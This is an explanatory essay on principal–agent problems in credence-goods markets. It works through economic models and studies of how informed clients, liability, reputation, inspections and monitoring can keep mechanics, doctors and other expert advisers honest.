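# How a Minority of Well-Informed Principals Can Discipline an Informed Adviser

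## Advice from someone who knows more

People who need a car repaired, a tooth examined or their savings invested usually ask someone who knows more than they do, and that person often earns more from some answers than from others. Economists treat such cases as principal–agent problems. The principal, or client in a market, is the person who relies on the advice. The adviser is the agent, who knows more about what the principal needs and may have different interests. What the adviser knows and the principal doesn't is called hidden information. It does no harm when both want the same thing, but when they don't, the principal may get less than an adviser who shared the principal's aims would deliver. The difference is called the agency loss.

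Some principals know more than others. Some of a mechanic's customers are retired mechanics, and some of a doctor's patients are doctors. A few such people may keep an adviser honest with everyone, or only with themselves, depending on details that a simple example illustrates.

### A car with one of two faults

Suppose a car's cooler leaks. Either a gasket has worn out, which is a minor fault, or the cooler has broken, which is a major one. A new gasket fixes only the minor fault, while a new cooler fixes both. The client knows how common each fault is but not which one this car has. The mechanic finds out by looking, then recommends a repair, carries one out and writes the bill. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses this example to explain a model from *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006).

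Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, put numbers into the model for a laboratory experiment. The two faults are equally likely. A working car is worth 10 to the client and a broken one nothing. Fitting a gasket costs the mechanic 2 and fitting a cooler costs 6. Looking at the car costs nothing, and if the two sides make no deal each of them gets 1.6 from elsewhere. Let the mechanic charge 6 for a gasket and 10 for a cooler. Averaged over the two faults, the possible outcomes are these:

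| What the mechanic does | Client's gain | Mechanic's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right repair, honest bill | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| New cooler for everyone | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| New gasket for everyone | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Right repair, but every bill is for a cooler | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Fitting a cooler when the car only needs a gasket is overtreatment. It costs the client 2 on average, and nobody gains the money because it is spent on unnecessary parts and labour. Fitting a gasket when the car needs a cooler is undertreatment, and the client loses 3. Billing for a cooler after fitting a gasket is overcharging. The client again loses 2, but the mechanic keeps it, so in the short run overcharging only transfers money. In the long run it also does harm, because people who fear being overcharged put off repairs or pay for several diagnoses.

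In general, if *h* is the probability of the major fault, *v* the value of a working car and *k* the extra cost of the expensive repair, then giving everyone the expensive repair wastes (1 − *h*)*k*, and giving everyone the cheap one wastes *h*(*v* − *k*). With *h* at one half, *v* at 10 and *k* at 4, the waste is 2 for the expensive repair and 3 for the cheap one.

How a mechanic can cheat a client depends on what the client can check. Suppose a client pays only if the car runs but never sees the work. If the car needs only a gasket, the mechanic can fit one and bill for a cooler, so there is no reason to fit the cooler, which costs more. If the client asks for the old parts back, overcharging becomes difficult, and a mechanic who wants to sell an unnecessary cooler must actually fit it.

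### Goods that buyers cannot judge

A client who drives away in a working car has learned very little, because three of the four combinations of fault and repair leave the car running. The exception is a gasket repair when the cooler is broken.

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose suitability the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The usual examples are repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, argue that fraud in these markets arises because the seller knows what the buyer needs and because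 one firm can diagnose and repair more cheaply than two separate firms could. Because of that saving, the firm that diagnoses a fault usually also profits from repairing it.

Estimates of how often experts cheat are patchy but substantial. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of all car repairs were unnecessary. That figure is decades old. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a more recent and better controlled study from Switzerland, in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists and 50 of them recommended some.

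### How prices alone can keep a mechanic honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that prices alone can remove the incentive to cheat, which is a little surprising given all this. Their proof uses four assumptions but needs only the first two and either one of the last two.

- **Homogeneity:** all clients have the same odds of a major fault and put the same value on a working car.
- **Commitment:** once the mechanic has recommended a repair, the client has it done there.
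- **Liability:** the mechanic cannot fit a gasket when the car needs a cooler.
- **Verifiability:** the mechanic cannot bill for a cooler after fitting a gasket, because the client can see and prove which part went in.

Suppose that verifiability holds and liability does not. The mechanic's profit on a job is the mark-up, which is the price minus the cost, so every customer gets whichever repair has the larger mark-up, a cooler or a gasket. If the mark-ups are equal, the mechanic has no reason to prefer either repair, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating makes the repair the car needs.

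Clients cannot see the fault, but they can see the mechanic's prices. With prices in whole numbers, clients who expect a cooler whatever the fault will pay at most 8, which leaves the mechanic a profit of 2. Clients who expect a gasket whatever the fault will pay at most 3, which leaves a profit of 1. If the mechanic charges 6 for a gasket and 10 for a cooler, the mark-ups are equal, so clients trust the diagnosis and the mechanic makes 4. Equal mark-ups are therefore the most profitable choice, even for a mechanic with no competitors, because the mechanic bears the cost of any cheating that clients foresee.

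Under liability without verifiability, clients cannot see the work, so they assume they will be billed the higher of the two posted prices. The mechanic may as well post a single price of 8 for both repairs and carry out the cheaper one that works, at an average cost of 4. The diagnosis no longer affects the bill, so the mechanic gains nothing by lying about it. If liability and verifiability both hold, the only remaining danger is overtreatment, and a mark-up on the gasket at least as large as the one on the cooler removes it. In all of these cases, competition between mechanics pushes prices down towards cost, so the gains go to the clients, but the logic stays the same.

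### What fails without each assumption

**Homogeneity.** When clients differ, a mechanic with market power can sell honest advice to some and worse service to the rest. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, clients differ in their odds of a major fault, and the mechanic posts two price lists. Clients who probably have a minor fault choose the list with equal mark-ups and get a real diagnosis. Clients who probably have a major fault choose the other list, which offers a new cooler at a bargain price without any serious diagnosis, so some of them replace the cooler needlessly. The bargain has to be wasteful, or the low-risk clients would switch to it. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) also finds that sellers discriminate through the amount of advice they give. Overtreatment results when clients differ mainly in how much the right service is likely to cost. If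 they differ in how much they value a working car, the result is undertreatment.

In the 2006 model this trouble disappears once mechanics compete, but in Chiu and Karni's model it persists. Two workshops charge the same hourly rate, and clients differ in their patience and in what it costs them to get another diagnosis. No equilibrium is free of fraud, and how much each workshop cheats depends on the length of the two queues. The results differ largely because of the prices. An hourly rate that ignores the queue makes a long job attractive to an idle workshop, whereas equal mark-ups would make the workshop indifferent between long and short jobs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer partly concede the point when they advise clients to look for an expert with a long queue.

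The **commitment** assumption matters only when clients cannot verify the repair. A single price for both repairs makes owners with a worn gasket subsidise owners with a broken cooler. If clients can leave after the diagnosis, a rival can offer only gaskets at a lower price and attract the cheap cases. Clients then try the gasket shop first and go elsewhere if it turns them away, so the owner of a broken cooler pays for two diagnoses. With the numbers above, this can happen whenever a diagnosis costs less than 2. If a rule keeps the price of the expensive repair close to its cost, mechanics may instead overcharge some of the time, while clients sometimes refuse an expensive recommendation and seek a second opinion. Neither problem arises when repairs are verifiable, because prices can stay close enough to cost that nobody gains by shopping around.

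With neither liability nor verifiability, the mechanic fits a gasket every time and bills for a cooler. The client foresees this. A gasket works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, and a client who can get 1.6 elsewhere will pay no more than 3 for it. That leaves the mechanic with 1, which is less than the 1.6 the mechanic can get elsewhere. They don't trade, although an honest repair would have left both better off. George Akerlof described the same collapse in 1970 for used cars, where buyers' fear of a bad car drives the good ones off the market.

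Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions in an experiment in which 936 students played sellers and clients over sixteen rounds, under different combinations of rules. When sellers faced neither liability nor verifiability, the market shrank but did not collapse. Clients traded 45 percent of the time, and the two sides realised 18 percent of the possible gains. Liability raised these figures to 82 and 84 percent. Verifiability hardly changed them, at 50 and 16 percent, though the theory predicts that it will be as effective as liability.

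The price lists explain most of that failure. Sellers under verifiability posted equal mark-ups in only about 4 percent of cases. Their most common list charged 6 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one, which looks fair and would split the gains evenly if the seller were honest. But it pays the seller 4 for the cheap repair and only 2 for the expensive one, and three in five clients who needed the expensive repair got the cheap one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had suspected in 2006 that people would not pay the same absolute mark-up on a fuse as on an engine. About one in six sellers under verifiability still provided the appropriate repair in all sixteen rounds, whatever the incentives.

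### Clients who can recognise bad advice

Liability succeeded in that experiment, where the software did not let sellers choose an insufficient repair. Courts would find liability harder to enforce. A badly repaired car may run for months before it fails, and by then it may fail for an unrelated reason. A long warranty covers more of these cases but gives the owner less reason to take care of the car. In medicine, good treatment often fails by chance, and a patient cannot prove to a judge that the pain is still there. Liability for insufficient work also gives no direct protection against overtreatment, since the overtreated client has no insufficient work to complain about.

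Reputation has the same weakness, because it depends on what earlier clients noticed, and someone with a needless new cooler may well recommend the mechanic to friends. When Dulleck and colleagues let clients recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and neither liability nor verifiability applied, overcharging fell from 88 to 62 percent and trade rose from 45 to 63 percent. Undertreatment stayed at a little over half of the cases where it was possible, and the gain in efficiency was not statistically significant. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also mention in passing models in which an expert's concern for reputation makes matters worse.

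Regulation can change what the adviser earns. Some countries bar doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe, and trade bodies publish standard working times for common repairs so that customers can check their bills. Separating diagnosis from treatment works well enough for prescriptions but badly for gearboxes, because the mechanic who has taken a gearbox apart to find the fault can also repair it most cheaply.

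An informed principal can recognise bad advice, whether from knowledge, from testing or from a second opinion. Liability, reputation and regulation try to make it less profitable to abuse hidden information, but they leave it hidden. An informed principal reduces how much is hidden, often before the repair begins, and can spot the unnecessary cooler that no court or gossip would catch. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a client who can make the diagnosis unaided may not face a credence-good problem at all. They also cite a Swiss study in which an ordinary person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The figure is only suggestive, because physicians' families may differ from other people in their health or their taste for surgery.

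If the gap does reflect what patients know, it benefits the physicians but not obviously anyone else. A gap that large means the surgeons' other patients did not get the same protection. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observed in 2006 that the literature had ignored differences in clients' expertise, and the cooler example shows why those differences might matter to everyone. A mechanic who cannot tell which clients would recognise a needless repair risks being caught whenever he cheats, so he may do better by being honest with everyone once the share of informed clients passes some threshold. A mechanic who can tell them apart may cheat only the uninformed. The question is therefore when a few informed principals protect everyone and when they protect only themselves.

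## How many informed clients keep an adviser honest

Suppose a mechanic treats all clients alike because he cannot tell which of them would recognise a needless repair. Call the share who would recognise it α. If he misleads everyone instead of being honest, he earns an extra *g* from each uninformed client and loses *L* with each informed one, who notices and leaves. Honesty pays at least as well when

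α*L* ≥ (1 − α)*g*,

so the smallest informed share that keeps him honest is

α* = *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If *g* is 2 and *L* is 18, this threshold share is 2/20, or a tenth. With 10 informed clients out of 100, a mechanic who misleads everyone gains 2 from each of the 90 uninformed clients and loses 18 on each of the 10 informed ones. Both sums are 180, so he gains nothing overall. With only 9 informed clients, he would come out 20 ahead, and he would mislead all 100.

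The share of clients who must be informed depends only on the ratio of *L* to *g*. When the two are equal, half the clients must be informed, and when *L* is 99 times *g*, one in a hundred is enough. The number of clients doesn't matter, so the same calculation applies to a mechanic with a single client who may or may not know about cars. If informed clients miss some of the tricks, more of them are needed. When they notice only half, the mechanic in the example needs a fifth of his clients to be informed instead of a tenth.

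Informed clients protect a mechanic's other clients only once there are enough of them. If nine clients in a hundred are informed, the other 91 have no protection, but a tenth informed client is enough to protect everybody. Across a whole town, protection would probably rise more gradually, because mechanics differ in what they can gain and lose, and each increase in the informed share would make honesty worthwhile for a few more of them.

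### A margin worth losing

The mechanic's prices determine much of what he can lose. Say he charges *p* for a job that costs him *c*₁ to do properly and *c*₀ to do badly, and that informed clients look at the part he is about to fit and walk out if it is the wrong one. Doing the job badly saves him *c*₁ − *c*₀ on each uninformed client, which is *g*. With each informed client he forfeits the profit on an honest job, *p* − *c*₁, which is *L*. The threshold is therefore

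α* = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (*p* − *c*₀).

Suppose a car needs a new cooler, which costs the mechanic 6, but he is tempted to fit a gasket that costs him 2 and bill for the cooler.

| Price of the job | Profit if honest (*L*) | Saving from cheating (*g*) | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 42 | 36 | 4 | 10% |

At a price of 6, the mechanic earns nothing from honest work, so he loses nothing when an informed client walks out, and he will cheat if even one client is uninformed. At 10, half the clients must be informed to keep him honest. He would have to charge 42 to lower that threshold to a tenth, but no client would pay that much to repair a car that is worth only 10 when it runs. If he has already fitted the gasket when the client notices, and cannot reuse it, he loses another 2. The threshold at a price of 10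 then drops to 40 percent, which is still much more than a small minority.

So informed clients can keep the mechanic honest only if he earns a margin worth losing, and competition tends to remove that margin. When prices alone kept him honest, rivals could push them down towards cost without doing harm. Here, a client who bargains the price down to 6 will probably be sold a gasket whether or not the car needs one.

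Armstrong (2014), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, derives the same condition for sellers whose worst product costs nothing to supply. The price multiplied by the informed share of buyers must at least equal the cost of good quality. He then shows that competing sellers cannot all settle on the same good quality. If they did, at a price that left a margin, any one could offer slightly better quality at that price and win every informed buyer. In equilibrium they post the same price but vary their quality unpredictably, and sometimes supply something worthless.

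In his example with two sellers, each cheats outright about 21 percent of the time when a tenth of buyers are informed, and 10 percent of the time when half are. The best quality either seller offers rises from 18 to 67 percent of the efficient level. The price stays above cost because uninformed buyers in this model understand the sellers' incentives and distrust a seller who undercuts the other. Their distrust preserves the profit margin that makes honesty worthwhile.

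### Repeat trade and publicity

A mechanic who loses a client usually loses more than one sale. Suppose a satisfied client returns after each visit nine times in ten, and so makes ten visits on average. At a price of 10, losing that client costs the mechanic 40 instead of 4, and the threshold falls from a half to 4/44, or one in eleven.

That calculation assumes that any client may be informed on any visit, perhaps because a knowledgeable friend came along. If the same people are informed every time, repeat trade may not help. Over ten visits, the mechanic gains 40 by cheating each uninformed client and loses 40 in profit from each informed one, so the threshold is back to one half. Repeat trade then helps only if clients come in more often than he has a chance to cheat them, for example regularly for tyres and oil but only once for a leaking cooler.

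With publicity, it matters less which clients are informed. If an informed client warns off nine other people, each of whom would have brought in an honest profit of 4, the adviser's loss also rises to 40. Arbel and Shapira (2019), in *Consumer Activism*, argue that a "crusading minority" disciplines sellers in roughly this way. They use "nudniks", from a Yiddish word for a busybody, for customers who demand to see the manager, post reviews and file lawsuits when most people would do nothing. A seller who cannot spot nudniks in advance has a reason to give everyone better service.

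Nudniks react to disappointment after the purchase, so they need not have read the contract or had any special knowledge beforehand. They are more plausible as a check on hotels than on mechanics, because publicity increases the effect of recognising bad advice but still depends on someone recognising it. Arbel and Shapira also concede that some nudniks pursue complaints whose resolution helps nobody else.

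### What "informed" meant in the original models

Economists first worked out the influence of informed buyers in the case of prices, where a seller who charges too much loses the buyers who compare. *Bargains and Ripoffs* (Salop and Stiglitz, 1977) describes a market in which informed buyers know every price and uninformed buyers know none. *A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) explains that the informed buyers in this market always go to a low-priced store, while the others shop at random. If enough buyers are informed, every store has to charge the low price. If fewer are, some stores can charge more and survive by selling to uninformed buyers who happen to walk in.

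Schwartz and Wilde brought the idea into legal scholarship in 1979. They wanted to explain the new economics of information to lawyers, who had found its mathematics almost inaccessible, and to ask when the state should intervene because buyers know too little. In their account, an informed buyer compares contract terms as well as prices before buying. Their claim became known as the informed minority theory, and Arbel and Shapira identify two assumptions behind it. The first is that sellers compete for the few customers who read the terms. The second, uniform conduct, is that sellers cannot give better terms only to those customers, because they use standard forms or cannot tell who reads. Arbel and Shapira note that later studies have cast doubt on whether enough people read contracts for the theory to work.

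Varian's own informed buyers simply buy from the cheapest seller. The rest choose a seller at random and pay the price as long as the product is worth that much to them. Armstrong (2015), in a revised *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, works through an example with two sellers and a product that costs nothing to make. Let it be worth 100 to every buyer. If both sellers charged 100, either could take all the informed buyers by charging 99. But once prices have fallen far enough, a seller does better to forget the informed buyers and charge 100 to whoever walks in. Neither can settle on a price, so both keep changing it unpredictably, and some of the time they hold what looks like a sale. Solving the example gives these average prices:

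| Informed share | Uninformed buyers pay | Informed buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 87 |
| 50% | 55 | 45 |
| 90% | 16 | 9 |

There is no threshold here, and every additional informed buyer lowers the price for everyone. But a small informed minority has little effect. When a tenth of buyers are informed, a price of 100 falls by only about 10, whereas the same share was enough for complete honesty in the first example of this section. Armstrong reports that an experiment with human sellers and computerised buyers matched the model's predictions quite closely.

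In a 1989 model by the economist Dale Stahl, uninformed buyers can get extra price quotes at a cost for each one, while informed buyers can compare all prices for free. As the share of informed buyers rises from none to all, prices fall from the monopoly level to the sellers' cost, as in Varian's model. In both models, adding sellers leaves uninformed buyers worse off, because each seller has less chance of being the cheapest and concentrates on the buyers who don't compare. Foucart finds a similar effect with intermediaries that recommend deals: under some conditions, a more concentrated market protects uninformed buyers better.

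Informed buyers may also have no effect on prices. Sellers who expect to compete for years may all keep to the monopoly price because each knows that a price cut would start a price war. When more buyers are informed, a price war does sellers more damage, but a seller who cuts its price also gains more customers immediately. In Armstrong's version of Varian's model, these effects on the incentive to cut prices cancel exactly, so collusion is as easy with many informed buyers as with few.

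### Savvy buyers who protect others and savvy buyers who live off them

Armstrong calls informed buyers "savvy" and uses the term "search externality" for cases where having more of them gets everyone a better deal. He suggests branded medicine as a likely example. In one study, only 9 percent of doctors bought brand-name headache remedies instead of chemically identical generics, compared with 26 percent of other people. The same study used a calibrated model to estimate that brand-name prices would fall if more people shopped like doctors, but nobody has observed such a fall.

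Hotel minibars are a simpler case, since a hotel can hardly charge different guests different prices for the same item. Savvy guests consider the minibar when they choose a hotel, while naive ones think only about the room. In Armstrong's example, where supplying the minibar costs nothing, its price falls from 0.50 when no guests are savvy to 0.33 when half are, and to zero when all are.

This result no longer holds under a slightly different assumption, that the other guests do think about the minibar but cannot see its prices when they book. They now suspect that a hotel with an unusually cheap room has an unusually expensive minibar, and they are right, because a hotel that attracts guests with a cheap room has less need to attract savvy ones with a cheap minibar. Hotels therefore gain less from cutting room prices. The cost of a stay, minus the value guests get from the minibar, rises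 from 0.63 with no savvy guests to 0.71 when half are savvy, and falls to 0.50 only when all are. With no savvy guests, everyone expects the highest minibar prices whatever the room costs, so a cheap room arouses no extra suspicion.

The effect of savvy buyers also depends on what they know. Suppose two sellers offer different products, and each product suits only some people. Buyers who can't tell in advance which one suits them take the cheaper one, which forces prices down, while buyers who can tell will pay more for the right one. In Armstrong's model of this market, prices and profits rise with the share of savvy buyers, so the knowledge that helps each savvy buyer makes the deal worse for the other buyers.

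Savvy buyers can even help others without making the adviser more honest. In a model that Armstrong developed with Jidong Zhou, suppliers sell the same product through a salesman and pay him a commission. Savvy buyers ignore him and choose the cheapest supplier, while the rest follow his advice. He recommends whichever supplier pays the highest commission, and that supplier also charges the highest price. If the product is worth 100, half the buyers are savvy and there are two suppliers, the lowest price is 50, and a supplier who charges 80 pays a commission of 30. More savvy buyers would push prices down, which would benefit the naive buyers, but the salesman would still send them to the most expensive supplier.

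The reverse of a search externality is a ripoff externality, in which naive customers pay for everyone else's bargain. Suppose a bank account costs 100 a year to run, and naive customers stumble into 60 a year of penalty fees that savvy customers avoid. If competition leaves the banks no profit, the yearly charge must equal the cost less the average penalty:

*P* = *C* − (1 − α)*R*,

where *C* is the cost of 100 and *R* the penalty of 60. When half the customers are savvy the charge is 70, so savvy customers pay 70 and naive ones pay 130 in all. When nine in ten are savvy the charge is 94, and the naive pay 154. Both groups pay more as the savvy share rises, because fewer people are left to provide the subsidy.

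British banking was much like this in 2006. According to Armstrong, fees for unauthorised overdrafts averaged £23 an item and made up about 30 percent of current-account revenue. Around three-quarters of customers paid none, while 1.4 million paid more than £500 each. The savvy majority in such a market has reason to oppose any rule that protects the minority.

The bank differs from Varian's sellers in the size of *L*. A savvy customer who avoids the penalty fee stays with the bank, so the bank loses nothing by having the fee. With *L* at zero, the threshold is *g*/*g*, or 100 percent. Informed clients discipline an adviser only if they take their business away or impose some other loss on him. A car owner who refuses an unnecessary cooler but buys a gasket from the same mechanic, at the mechanic's usual profit, does not protect other customers.

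### Random checks

An inspector can take the place of the informed clients. Suppose the mechanic knows that an inspector examines a certain share of jobs but cannot predict which ones. The chance of an inspection then replaces α in his calculation. If cheating gains him 2 when nobody checks and costs him 18 when somebody does, checking a tenth of jobs at random keeps him honest, even if none of his clients knows anything about cars.

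One clear advantage of inspection over informed clients is that the mechanic can lose more than his margin. At a price of 6 he had no margin to lose, so no informed share short of 100 percent would have restrained him. Cheating saves him 4, so a fine of 76 lowers the threshold to 4/80, and the inspector needs to check only one job in twenty. The inspector must still be able to recognise a bad repair and prove it, and the mechanic must be able to pay the fine.

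A model of monitoring without a loss shows that the loss is essential. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023) considers an expert who announces prices and a diagnostic test. With a known probability, called credibility, a monitor makes the expert report the test result truthfully. Otherwise the expert can report anything, and the client never learns whether the monitor intervened. Treatment is verifiable, so the expert cannot overcharge.

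This model also has a threshold. As before, *h* is the probability of a serious problem and *k* the extra cost of treating it. Let *d* be the extra harm that a serious problem does if nobody treats it. The critical probability of monitoring is

χ* = (*k* − *hd*) / ((1 − *h*)*k*),

or zero if that comes out negative. Suppose the two treatments cost 2 and 6, the untreated problems do harm worth 6 and 14, and a quarter of problems are serious. Then *k* is 4, *d* is 8, and the threshold is two-thirds.

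Below two-thirds, the expert can earn a profit of at most 4 per client. One way to earn it is to charge the equal mark-up prices of 6 and 10 and diagnose honestly. Clients then gain 1 each on average. The expert can make the same profit in other ways, so clients may gain less.

When the probability of monitoring is above two-thirds, clients trust a serious diagnosis enough for the expert to charge extra for it. At 80 percent, the expert's most profitable prices are 6 and 11. Whenever the monitor is absent, the expert recommends the serious treatment to everyone, and 15 clients in 100 buy it needlessly. More monitoring makes diagnoses more credible, but the expert raises the price until the clients' average gain is zero. The expert's profit rises to 4.40.

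Monitoring in this model corrects a lie but does not punish it. An expert who meant to lie but had to tell the truth earns the same as an honest expert, so *L* is zero, as it was for the bank. Hu and Lei conclude that this kind of monitoring does not protect clients while the expert controls the prices. If a regulator fixes the prices, more monitoring still does not raise the maximum that clients can gain, but fixing them at equal mark-ups does help. A small cut in the price of the minor treatment can leave clients much worse off, because it gives the expert a reason to recommend the other treatment.

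## Why few clients become informed

A client who wants to recognise a needless repair can read about coolers, pay another mechanic to look at the car or take along a friend who understands engines. All of this costs time or money, and a client will bear the cost only if trusting the mechanic would probably cost more. Say that checking costs a client *k*, that trusting bad advice costs *b*, and that the mechanic gives bad advice a fraction *m* of the time. Checking is then worthwhile when

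*mb* > *k*.

If the mechanic were always honest, *m* would be zero and nobody would pay to check. But a mechanic whose clients never check has no reason to be honest, so complete honesty cannot last if checking costs anything. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made the same argument about financial markets in 1980. If share prices reflected everything that research could uncover, no trader would pay for research, but prices could not reflect those findings unless someone did the research.

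Constant cheating cannot last either if checking costs less than trusting bad advice, because every client would check and the mechanic would lose them all. The outcome lies between constant honesty and constant cheating, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. The mechanic is indifferent between honesty and cheating when the informed share equals the threshold, *g*/(*g* + *L*), and clients are indifferent between checking and trusting when *m* = *k*/*b*.

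Suppose the mechanic gains 2 from each uninformed client he misleads and loses 18 with each informed one, checking costs a client 1, and bad advice costs a client 5. Then a tenth of the clients check, and the mechanic gives bad advice a fifth of the time. Clients who check pay 1, and those who don't lose 5 a fifth of the time, which also averages 1.

A heavier penalty does not make this mechanic more honest. If *L* rises from 18 to 98, the share of clients who check falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, but he still cheats a fifth of the time, because clients check less until cheating is again common enough to make checking worthwhile. Cheaper checking does reduce cheating. If *k* falls to 0.5, he cheats a tenth of the time, even though no more clients check.

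Together, a hundred such clients lose 100. If eleven of them could commit to checking every time, the mechanic would do better by being honest with everyone, and the total cost would be 11. But each of the eleven would rather save the 1 that checking costs and rely on the other ten. This free riding leaves clients as a group much worse off than they need to be.

### When checking is easier for some than for others

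In practice, some clients can check more easily than others. In *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, Gao and Ma (2026) study a platform that recommends products to consumers who differ in this way. Suppose the platform earns 4 when a consumer takes a risky product and 3 when a consumer takes a safe one. If it falsely recommends the risky product, it gains 1 when the consumer doesn't check and loses 3 when the consumer does, so lying is unprofitable if more than a quarter of consumers check.

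The quarter of consumers with the lowest checking costs therefore check. The platform recommends bad products until the expected harm equals the highest checking cost in that quarter. If checking costs fall for everyone, a quarter of consumers still check, but it takes fewer false recommendations to make them do so. Gao and Ma prove that in this setting lower checking costs never increase false recommendations or make consumers worse off.

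The result depends on the platform deciding case by case. A platform that can commit to a standard in advance will consider how the standard affects consumers' willingness to check, and cheaper checking can then leave consumers worse off. In one of Gao and Ma's examples, half the products are bad, and 70 percent of consumers can check for about a twentieth of what it costs the rest. As checking gets cheaper, the share of bad products that the platform recommends jumps at one point from 39 to 92 percent, and consumer welfare falls by 6 percent.

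Before the jump, the platform sets a fairly high standard, which persuades about a third of savvy consumers to accept its recommendations without checking, so they sometimes accept a bad product. After the jump, the platform stops trying to persuade savvy consumers and exploits everyone else, so almost all savvy consumers check. Even so, the commitment never makes consumers worse off. Without it, a platform that earned nothing from safe products, as in this example, would recommend every bad product.

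### When free checking leaves the client with nothing

An adviser who sets prices can also keep the gains from cheaper checking for himself. Kim's *Trust, but Verify* (2025) analyses an expert with no competitors who posts a price for each treatment and then recommends one. The client can buy a test of that recommendation, as thorough as she likes, at a cost of *k* per unit of information. The expert must fix the problem, but the client cannot see which treatment he used.

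In Kim's numerical example, a quarter of problems are major. Treating a major problem is worth 5 to the client and costs the expert 4, while treating a minor one is worth 3 and costs 1. The price of the minor treatment is always 3. Solving the example for three values of *k* gives these averages per client:

| Cost of information | Price of major treatment | Expert's profit | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
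| Free | 5 | 1.750 | 0 |
| *k* = 0.1 | 4.82 | 1.667 | 0.013 |
| Prohibitive | 5 | 1.625 | 0 |

When information is too expensive, the client protects herself by refusing half of all recommendations for the major treatment. The expert earns 2 by honestly selling the minor treatment. Passing off a minor problem as a major one would earn him 4, but only half the time, so on average he gains nothing by lying. The refusals leave half of the major problems untreated, which is wasteful. The expert keeps the remaining surplus by charging the client the full value of each treatment.

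Free information removes that waste, and the expert keeps the gain. He knows the client can check everything, so he doesn't lie, and she pays the full value. She can't credibly threaten not to check unless he lowers the price, because checking costs her nothing.

At a moderate *k* she can make that threat. With the price at 5, a client who paid for a test would lose money even if it confirmed the diagnosis, so she wouldn't buy one. The expert cuts the price to make a test worthwhile. The cut must more than cover the cost of the test, because otherwise she could choose a slightly less thorough one and keep the difference. He must also cheat occasionally, in this example on about one in forty minor problems. If he never did, she would stop checking, and he would start cheating.

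The client gains less than 1 percent of the total. Even that gain depends on the expert's monopoly, since rivals might compete away the profit he makes when information is free. Kim leaves competition for later work. Peter Achim and Willy Lefez reach a more extreme result in a related model, according to *When Too Much Information Kills the Deal*. In their model, a seller chooses a product's quality, the buyer can pay to verify it, and information that is too precise can prevent any trade.

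### One or two shoppers in a thousand

Contracts are a good test of how many people choose to become informed, because reading one is a form of checking that researchers can observe. How many people read them also matters in court. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 American case, Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a software licence, reasoning that competition among sellers, rather than judicial revision, protects consumers. His argument depends on some consumers comparing terms.

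In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it.

A working paper with the same main title, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), gives more detail on a slightly smaller sample of 45,091 households and 66 companies. The households belonged to a panel whose members had installed software that recorded every page they visited and how long they stayed. The data covered January 2007. All the companies posted their licences online, but none made buyers agree to one while paying.

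Shoppers opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software. Some of those visitors may not have intended to buy anything, so Bakos and colleagues also looked only at people who had started to pay. Of those 3,534 people, 6 had opened the licence. Half the visits to a licence page lasted no more than 29 seconds. The average licence was 2,277 words long, which would take a typical adult at least eight minutes to read.

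Bakos and colleagues then asked how many readers are needed to discipline a seller. From the prices that software companies charge for support, they estimated that good terms cost a seller about a fifth of the product's price. Suppose a program sells for 100 and costs nothing to copy, and good terms cost 20. Then *g* is 20, *L* is 80, and a fifth of shoppers would have to be informed. The estimate is rough, but one or two readers in a thousand would be enough only if it were about a hundred times too high.

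The few people who did open licences seem to have weighed the effort of reading against the benefit. They opened them more often at smaller companies, and about three times as often on visits to companies that gave software away, which they may have found suspicious. But for most shoppers the benefit is tiny. Arbel and Shapira point out that a one-in-a-hundred chance of a lawsuit is remote for a single customer, while a firm with a hundred such customers can expect one lawsuit. A customer who finds a bad term usually cannot negotiate it away. If the effort of reading outweighs the expected loss from bad terms, then *k* exceeds *b*, and nobody reads, however bad the terms are.

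Online shoppers can reach a product's licence agreement, and a competitor's, with a few clicks. Bakos and colleagues therefore conclude that people stay uninformed because licences are hard to read and understand, not because they are hard to find. If so, making sellers display them more prominently will achieve little. In a separate study, Marotta-Wurgler found that asking buyers to click "I agree" near a link to the terms increased reading by only 0.36 percent, as Ayres and Schwartz report in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*.

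### Whether others can do the reading

None of this proves that the terms are bad. Another of Marotta-Wurgler's studies, which Bakos and colleagues cite, covered 647 software licences. Nearly all were harsher on buyers than the rules that would apply without a licence, but some stayed above the legal minimum, so something other than large numbers of careful readers may be restraining sellers.

Publicity is one candidate, since a single reader with an audience can cost a seller far more than one sale. In the software example, an honest sale earns 80. If one shopper in a thousand reads the licence, bad terms become unprofitable only if each reader who finds them costs the seller about 250 sales. An ordinary customer could rarely do that, but a journalist might. Journalists also have their own reason to read the licence, because they can sell the story.

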